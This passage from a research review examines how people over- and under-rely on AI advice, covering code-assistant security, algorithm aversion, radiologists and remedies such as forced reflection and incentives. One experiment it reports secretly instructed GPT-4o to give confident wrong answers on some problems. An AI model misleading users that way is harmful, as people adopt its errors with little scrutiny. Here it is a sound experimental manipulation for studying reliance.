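| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their code as more secure, on average, than people without it did. If both results are right, the assistant made people more confident in their code while making it less secure.

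The study is too small to be conclusive. The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience, the odds of writing secure code across all five tasks were roughly half as high with the assistant, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). They highlight that on the encryption task, people whose code was insecure rated its security at 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without, but the 2.0 average seems to come from only two people.

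Still, the recordings of people at work show how AI can remove a warning. The assistant often chose software libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. Someone who found such a library alone might have read that documentation, but someone who pasted in the assistant's code had no reason to. One participant got code that was missing a line, fixed the error, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it. Nothing in that process indicated whether the code was safe.

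Participants who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure code, and 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested. Distrust may have led people to edit the assistant's code, or people who knew about security may have noticed its flaws.

A more recent experiment did not confirm that AI makes programmers more overconfident. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave programmers two security tasks with or without GitHub Copilot. Nobody's code was fully secure, but most people believed theirs was, and this overconfidence appeared both with and without Copilot. On one task, three people without Copilot and one with it said their code was insecure. On the other, five without it and two with it did. Neither difference was statistically significant.

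### When the chatbot is wrong on purpose

If people judge their answers by how well an AI usually performs, their confidence should stay high when the AI starts making mistakes. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with seven problems where a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

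In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some randomly chosen problems and the obvious wrong answer to the others, with a short, confident explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

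| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| AI available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that the AI misled some people who would otherwise have been right. But the 80% figure overstates its influence, because its wrong answers were ones people often give on their own. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as having followed it. The experiment also didn't measure how carefully people thought about their answers.

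Average confidence was 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it, a rise of 11.7 points. If the AI was right half the time, people with access to it got about 51% correct, a rise of 5.5 points, so their confidence rose about twice as much as their performance.

That ratio depends on how often the researchers made the AI fail. Their figures imply that accuracy would have risen by 11.7 points, as much as confidence did, if the AI had been right on about two-thirds of the problems. If it had always been right, accuracy would have risen by 25 points. People who had used ChatGPT before had good reason to expect it to be right more than half the time, so their extra confidence may have been a sensible guess that the experiment was designed to make wrong.

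People's confidence fell too little when the AI made errors. Each additional wrong answer from the AI should have lowered a person's expected score by about 5.6 percentage points, but their confidence fell by only 1.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In a later experiment, 450 people recruited online rated their confidence in each answer separately. They were equally confident whether the AI was set to be right or wrong, although they got 74% correct when it was right and 38% when it was wrong. Still, the answers they were more confident in were more likely to be right.

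In that experiment, the overall rise in confidence was closer to the rise in performance. Confidence was 4.7 points higher on problems where AI was available than on one problem without it, and accuracy was about 3 points higher if the AI was right half the time.

Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own. The confidence ratings in their study can't show whether this happens, since someone who is sure of an answer because ChatGPT gave it would choose the same rating as someone who thinks they solved the problem themselves. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender to the AI isn't always irrational.

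### What people expect of themselves after practising with AI

A better way to test whether people mistake the AI's ability for their own is to let them practise with it and then ask them to predict their scores on a later test. *Designing Against Deskilling* did this with 704 people in five groups, using a final test of six questions. If AI had convinced people that they had mastered the material, those who practised with it should have predicted scores that were too high.

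All five groups predicted scores that were too low. People who practised without AI underestimated theirs by an average of 0.93 questions, and people who practised with ordinary AI access by 0.53. The differences among the groups were not statistically significant. Taken alone, the gap between these two groups would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.04 by a standard calculation), but it is one of ten possible comparisons. At most, AI made people slightly less modest about their scores, which happened to make their predictions more accurate.

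The AUC was 0.70 for the group that practiced with AI and 0.75 for the group that practiced without it, and this difference was not significant either.

### Professionals, students and paid participants

Most of these results come from students and paid online participants. Fernandes and colleagues recruited only through Prolific, and Shaw and Nave used Prolific and a university laboratory. In Perry and colleagues' study, 85% of the participants were students and about seven were professional programmers. These groups had little at stake and often little expertise in the task. A lawyer checking a contract written by AI knows better what a good contract looks like, and may later find out if she missed something.

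Even experts can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the experienced developers in METR's study did when they estimated the time it saved them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who first answered on their own scored higher after seeing the AI's answers, and nearly all of them said they felt more confident. But the trial didn't measure how much more confident they felt, so it doesn't show whether their confidence rose too far.

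A survey from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of occupations. Its 319 respondents, who all used AI at work at least once a week, gave 936 usable examples of tasks they had done with it, from writing a specification for a client to looking for trading strategies. They said they had thought critically in 59% of these tasks, for instance by checking the output against other sources.

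People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it without AI were more likely to. Respondents also said that critical thinking usually took less effort with AI.

The survey is correlational and relies on self-reports. It did not measure the quality of anyone's work, so it can't show that confidence in AI was misplaced or that less critical thinking led to worse results. It also can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. The AI may have been more reliable on some tasks, which would justify more confidence and less checking. People may also have remembered a task as needing little thought because it went well. Lee and colleagues point out that someone may have thought carefully before deciding to use an AI's text unchanged.

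The survey suggests that workers distinguish between the AI's ability and their own. They rated the two separately for each task, and the ratings were related to critical thinking in opposite directions. That pattern would be surprising if people generally mistook the AI's ability for their own.

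## Why do people also reject good AI advice?

People who rate the AI's ability and their own separately can still get the comparison wrong. Often they think too highly of their own judgement and turn down better advice, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the participants in the MIT fact-checking experiment did. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) trace the complaint that people reject better advice to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl described experts who would not believe that a simple statistical formula could predict better than they did.

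### After seeing the machine make mistakes

In the best-known experiments on this question, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between human forecasts and those of a statistical model. In the first of the five studies, 361 people used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well MBA students had done compared with their classmates. Three groups first went through 15 practice cases and learned the right answer after each. One group saw only the model's forecasts, one made only their own, and one did both. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for ten paid cases, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

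People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, though in one of the four studies that made this comparison the difference could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and argue that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

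Losing some confidence was reasonable, because people started out expecting far too much. For the first study, the table shows how many forecasts people expected to fall within five percentiles of the truth, and how many did.

| | Model's forecasts | Own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who skipped practice | 47% | 37% |
| Expected by people who saw both in practice | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share in the paid cases | 18% | 14% |

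Those who saw both had more accurate beliefs than those who saw neither. They still rated the model about five points better than themselves, close to the true gap of four. Their mistake was in how they acted on these beliefs. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

The mistake cost them only about 40 cents on average, so some may have preferred to rely on their own forecasts. That can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model err also put people off it when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. People also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which would be a good reason to choose a human's forecasts. But nobody got feedback during the paid cases, so a human couldn't have learned from mistakes made in them.

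### Before seeing any mistakes

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. The weight of advice was 0.45 when people thought the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. People also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. On average, 119 researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer human advice.

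The two sets of findings are consistent once we consider whether people had seen the algorithm perform. Logg's participants never learned how well it had done. In Dietvorst's studies, too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated one of those studies without practice cases, 88% of people chose the model over another participant's estimate.

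However, only 66% chose the model over their own estimate, which suggests that self-confidence matters separately from distrust of machines. Another of Dietvorst's studies supports this. Some people earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to be within five. The easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often, even though the target was easier for the model too.

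People can prefer machine advice to human advice and still use too little of it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some of their 671 participants that their advice was an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses, and told the others that it came from one randomly chosen person. The weight of advice was 0.34 for the algorithm and 0.24 for the person. Logg and colleagues calculate that it should have been about 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, so participants underused the algorithm's advice by more, even though they gave it more weight.

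The problem was worse among experts. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source when they forecast events such as the start of Brexit. With the algorithm's advice, they were less accurate than members of the public. That comparison rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them.

People may also be more reluctant to take AI advice in some fields than in others. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) list medical decisions and tasks that seem subjective, though the attraction experiment shows that a subjective task doesn't always put people off. The medical evidence is less clear than it first appeared. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reexamined the data from a well-known study and found that people had preferred the human only when both had the same track record, and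 had preferred the AI when they knew it performed better.

### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

Professionals can take a good AI's advice seriously and still not benefit from it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which revises the analysis in a 2023 working paper, describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability that each abnormality was present. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its estimate and the radiologist's own would have been more accurate still. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they closed about 18% of the average gap between those estimates and their own, but on average they became no more accurate.

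To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the way the radiologists changed their minds:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. The estimates for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would.

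Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI makes a prediction that is four times as likely when an abnormality is present as when it is absent. If her evidence and the AI's are independent, she should raise her estimate to 50%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to 30%.

A radiologist who gives the AI's advice too little weight misses some of its benefit, but this does no harm because she still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also updated as if the AI's evidence were entirely separate from their own, and this mistake did cause harm. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so she has already taken into account much of what the AI has detected.

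Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality, the AI gives a probability of 30%, and the radiologist's own estimate is 50%. The AI's figure is three times the usual rate, so on its own it looks like evidence for the abnormality. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow that worried her and rates it as less suspicious, its figure may be a reason to lower her estimate. If she treats it as separate evidence, she raises her estimate to 59% under the estimated weights. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise concludes from theory that extra information can harm the decisions of someone who counts overlapping evidence twice, although it never harms an ideal reasoner's decisions on average.

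The radiologists' answers show this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. They did better with AI when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. About 48% of the radiologists improved with AI.

"Accurate" here means agreeing with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, since there is often no definitive test. The results held when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways. The AI dates from 2019, so its lead over the radiologists is weak evidence of how current systems would compare, though how people combine an AI's evidence with their own may have changed less.

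More recent evidence from everyday practice is hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with it fell sharply at first, then levelled off. Even after years of use, some radiologists disagreed with it much more than others. The initial fall could mean they had learned to trust a good tool, or that they had stopped checking it.

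### Did doctors reject GPT-4's advice?

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial that became a common example of doctors failing to benefit from a chatbot that outperformed them. They gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

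The trial doesn't show that the doctors saw good advice and rejected it. The researchers had refined their own prompt and gave GPT-4 each case in full, whereas the doctors had no training in using it, and five of the 25 given GPT-4 had never used a chatbot. A doctor who asked a narrow question would not have seen the answer that scored 92%. The scoring also rewarded listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which may favour a model that completes every field over a doctor who is short of time. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other proposed reasons, including that doctors stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of them.

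The later trial by Everett and colleagues used the same kind of cases and scoring as Goh's trial, but required every doctor to paste in the whole case. The doctors scored nearly as well as the AI alone, which suggests that poor prompting is a large part of the answer. But the trial involved different doctors about a year later, and its customised model also set out its answers more helpfully, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the pasting.

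GPT-4 has also improved doctors' decisions about treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

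A more recent trial with kidney cases gives better evidence of underreliance. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The doctors therefore got about half of the improvement they would have got by copying GPT-5's answers. They saw fixed suggestions and didn't have to write prompts, so if those suggestions were as good as GPT-5's own answers, the doctors must have rejected or overlooked many correct ones. The AI seldom led a doctor to make the opposite error of abandoning a correct diagnosis.

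### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that, on average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result with AI would be at about the 74th percentile of results from people alone, but at about the 41st percentile of results from the better of the two.

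*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that when the AI was stronger than the people, people with AI usually did worse than the AI alone. When the people were stronger, the combination did better than either alone. Combinations also performed worse on decisions but better on content creation tasks.

In a task where people see the AI's answer and then decide, anyone who accepted every answer would score as well as the AI. Someone who scores lower must have been wrong more often than right when they overruled it, so losses when the AI is stronger than the person point to underreliance, not to following bad advice. By the same reasoning, someone who does worse with AI than alone must have lost more by following it than they gained. As AI improves, it will be stronger than people in more tasks, and underreliance should become more important.

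The benchmark is demanding, though. Suppose a person and an AI are both right 70% of the time, but chance moves each measured score up or down by about three points. The higher of the two scores will average 71.7%, so a combination that is also right 70% of the time will seem worse than the better of the two. Such luck could explain part of the 0.23, especially in small experiments.

The result may also depend on which experiments are included. *Confirmation bias* notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most experiments lacked features that help participants learn when to trust the AI, such as feedback on how their decisions turned out. Experiments with such feedback had better results, though this finding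 is tentative.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro and Almaatouq, 2026) describes the newest version of the meta-analysis, which automatically adds new studies as they appear. As of October, it still showed that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI.

### Can the same person make both errors?

People can show both complacency and algorithm aversion if different conditions produce them. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after every practice case, so the model's mistakes were obvious. Complacency develops where mistakes are hard to see. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to accept algorithms more readily when they don't see the errors. A lawyer might rely on a chatbot too much for months, discover an invented precedent, and then refuse to use the chatbot even for tasks it does well.

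People who have already worked out their own answer also seem more likely to discount advice, as Logg's professionals did. People who are busy with something else or know little about the subject have less of an opinion to weigh against it. Fluent text can therefore persuade a beginner but not an expert. It can also affect people who think they are on their guard. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany. Most insisted that they made the decisions themselves, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Yet some said fluent, plausible answers were persuasive, and three recalled a case in which an answer had nearly swayed them too far.

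How the AI presents its advice can change which error is more common. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. With the model's standard output, they followed wrong diagnoses in only 25% to 31%. The model may have been wrong on different cases in each format, which could explain part of the difference.

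Both kinds of error can appear within one short task. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then learned which answer an AI rated more likely. If an AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the person's, someone who is undecided should move 30 percentage points towards its answer, while someone who is 95% sure of the opposite should move only 12. On average, people instead moved further when the AI's answer contradicted a firm belief than when they were unsure. When they already thought it at least 62% likely that the person in the photograph was over 21, they hardly changed their estimate after learning that the AI gave the same answer.

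The large shifts may have been sensible, since people who feel 95% sure are often wrong more than 5% of the time. Ignoring the AI when it agrees is harder to justify, unless its judgement just duplicates the person's own. People may have taken "more likely over 21" to mean only that the probability was above 50%, which they already believed. The same pattern appeared when the researchers told people how accurate the AI was.

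In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, neither experience nor skill predicted which radiologists would gain from the AI. Those who gained more had a more accurate idea of how often they themselves were right.

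## Does the misjudgement shrink when a suspected cause is removed?

If some radiologists gained from the AI because they judged themselves accurately, correcting people's view of themselves might help them use AI better. Researchers have tried this and several other remedies, and the results also help to identify causes. For example, if people follow fewer wrong answers once checking becomes easier, the effort of checking was probably part of the problem.

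A remedy can reduce overreliance without helping people spot errors. Suppose an AI model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user accepts 90% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. She accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. After a warning, she accepts 60% of each, which is 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. She is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She would have been better at it if she had accepted 12 wrong answers and still accepted 72 right ones.

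### Making people think before they accept

An interface can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for flavour and carbohydrates, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

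Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table combines the last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
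| Wrong suggestion followed | none given | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection undid a little under half of the damage from wrong suggestions. The overall scores imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forced reflection. That five-point loss is much smaller than the 16-point fall in following wrong suggestions, so people probably got better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Copying every suggestion would have found the right ingredient in 75% of meals, more than any group managed.

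It is harder to say which cause the designs removed. All three gave people a chance to form a view before they saw the suggestion, so either less anchoring or more thought could explain the result. Other experiments in which people answered first have had mixed results. And in the design with the button, anyone who didn't click had no suggestion to follow.

Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, but the average ratings show a milder dislike. People found the forced designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult, and the small drops in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. The clearest dislike came from people who enjoy demanding mental work. Their rating for wanting frequent use of the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44.

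Only thin evidence suggests that forced reflection widens the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking, who supposedly benefited most, and the rest. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second, a nearly equal gain. The groups differed more when the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, with scores rising from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second.

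### When an explanation makes checking cheap

If people accept wrong answers because they can't see how the AI reached them, explanations should help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three sets of problems and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

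Language models' explanations have had the same effect. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction can help people tell wrong answers from correct ones because it gives them a reason to doubt that particular answer.

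*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes the difference to what people gain from checking and how much work it takes. Suppose a chatbot says that a contract has a 30-day notice period. A reader can check this in ten seconds if the chatbot links to the clause, but if it adds a page of legal argument instead, she may find it easier to read the contract herself or to believe the chatbot.

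When the researchers made the task harder to do alone, people who saw explanations used them and followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only its predictions. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, overreliance rose. People also gave up some of their pay to have an AI with clearer explanations, which suggests that they weighed the effort of checking and did not just overlook the chance to check.

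Easy checking isn't always enough, though. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment could check the instructions by glancing at a gauge, but they still followed most of the wrong ones while they were busy steering. People whose attention is elsewhere may skip even a ten-second check.

### Paying people to be right

Money should also reduce overreliance if people skip checks because the effort isn't worth it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for someone who knows exactly how good she and the AI are. She should accept the AI's answer when

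P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty).

Suppose a person earns 6 points for a right answer and loses 4 for a wrong one, and the effort of solving a problem is as bad for her as losing 2 points. If she would be right 80% of the time, she does just as well by accepting answers from an AI that is right 60% of the time, because either choice is worth 2 points on average. A bonus of 2.5 points for each problem she solves correctly herself would offset the effort, and she would then accept the AI's answers only if they were right at least 80% of the time.

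Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. An image classifier offered an answer and showed its confidence. Participants could accept the answer or click to solve the problem themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer either way. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for solving the problem themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, but got a 6-pence bonus only for pictures on which the AI had low confidence.

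| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accepted, pictures where the AI does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| AI accepted, pictures where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Holstein and colleagues say that both bonuses caused underreliance, because people accepted fewer of the AI's answers on the pictures where the AI does better. But accuracy on those pictures went up, probably because people clicked to solve the problem themselves and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. The rate of doing this was 45% in the group with a bonus on every picture and 17% in the group with none. Some of these people agreed with the AI, and some admitted they wanted the bonus. So the drop in accepted answers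 overstates how far people stopped using the AI's advice.

The targeted bonus looks better because accuracy rose most where people had more to contribute than the AI. It also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed slightly fewer pictures. The overall gain was tiny, at one percentage point (0.09 standard deviations). Holstein and colleagues report it as highly significant after weighting the participants, but an ordinary comparison of 60 people per group could not distinguish it from chance.

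Other results on bonuses conflict. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports that a larger bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus did not reduce it. On questions the model got wrong, people working without AI answered 67.1% correctly when they could earn a bonus and 61.4% when they couldn't, so the bonus did make them try harder. But it reduced the benefit of the AI's help, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

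### When people don't know that the AI is wrong

Financial incentives can make people more careful without showing them how often the AI makes mistakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, chosen because a language model nearly always got them wrong. Participants could choose whether to consult the model and could always decline to answer. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

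The table shows results from the fourth of their five experiments. It had 843 participants, and those playing for money saw a reminder of the payments with every question.

| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Questions on which people consulted the AI, of 6 | none available | none available | 5.3 | 4.5 |

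Payments led people to consult the AI less and answer more questions correctly, which supports the idea that some of their overreliance was a choice. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence, people with AI reported average confidence of 76 out of 100 without payments and 74 with them. Answering makes money on average when the chance of being right is above 50%, so answering at 74% would have made sense if that confidence had been accurate. The group with payments was right only 17% of the time. They declined to answer too rarely mainly because they were far too confident, and the payments barely changed their confidence.

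Their confidence was more reasonable than it looks, because newer models often answered most of these questions correctly, and people used to those models had little reason to expect almost constant failure. The design also doesn't test whether people can tell correct answers from wrong ones. When nearly every answer is wrong, people who simply avoid the AI benefit as much as people who spot its errors.

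Making people answerable to someone else may have a similar effect to offering them money. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors. In these errors, people follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The reduction alone doesn't show that people got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because someone who distrusted every recommendation would also make fewer commission errors.

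Accountability helped professionals less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with. Pilots may also feel accountable on every flight, in which case the experiment would have added little to what they already felt.

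The pilots sometimes remembered seeing evidence they had expected but that was never there. A pilot who remembers a reading that confirmed the computer's message will believe she checked the message. Telling her to check more carefully may achieve little, because she thinks she already does.

### Practising with failures

A warning that a tool can fail is easy to forget when the tool keeps working. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus direct experience of failure. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them also saw it miss two faults out of ten, while the others saw it work perfectly.

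In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in practice. The groups were small, so these percentages represent roughly eight people and two people. But the second group had looked up more readings before the early faults, about 19 a minute compared with 14, so the difference wasn't just luck on a single fault.

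The aid later missed another fault, and this time 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked it. The warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training.

Practice with missed faults made no difference to how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, however, people who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid reported nothing.

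These experiments nearly meet Moray's demand for a standard of proper checking, because the researchers worked out which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who followed it had looked up only 49%. This links the errors to too little checking. But a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, so more checking would not have helped them.

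If the results carry over to chatbots, a lawyer who has caught one inventing a precedent may start checking its citations but still trust its summaries to be complete until she also catches it leaving something out. This distrust is at least selective, whereas a general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't single out any kind of error.

### Telling people how well they are doing

Feedback could correct people's beliefs about the AI, themselves or both. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered people money for each problem and told them how they had done on it. Performance changed, but people with faulty AI still did worse than people without AI. Because the researchers added money and feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The AI's errors also fell on randomly chosen problems, so the feedback could teach people to trust it less overall, but not which answer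 to reject next.

Correcting people's view of their own ability has not stopped them from following bad advice either. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reanalysed data from *Knowing About Knowing*, in which some people took a tutorial on judging their own performance at logical reasoning. Among those who had misjudged themselves at first, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14, though some of that fall may be regression to the mean. When the AI was misleading, the tutorial made no detectable difference to how often people reached the right answer (the estimated change was −1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −8.9 to +6.0).

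This makes sense, because someone who knows they get 60% of problems right still can't tell whether the AI's answer to a particular problem is wrong. The radiologists with more accurate self-knowledge may have gained more from AI for some other reason, such as being better at judging evidence in general.

Immediate feedback seems to reduce a different error more. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and could stay there after the AI was removed. Telling people straight away whether each decision was correct weakened this effect.

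Information about the AI can help more than information about the user. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an interface and found that showing the AI's confidence improved people's performance. Asking users for self-reported feedback did not, and displaying performance had only a borderline effect.

A log of working time would probably not correct the speedup illusion by itself. The developers in METR's study kept one and still believed that AI had saved them time, and in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, using AI did not correct people's estimates. A log of AI-assisted work can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. A more useful log would cover similar tasks, randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and show the user the average time for each group.

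### Which causes gain support?

Of the suspected causes, reduced effort has the best support. Forced reflection, easier explanations and bonuses all change how much people think or how much they gain from thinking, and each reduced overreliance in at least one experiment. This suggests that people who accept wrong answers are often able to do better, but it doesn't show that they misjudged whether checking was worthwhile. Someone who checks more when offered a bonus may have been right that it wasn't worth checking before.

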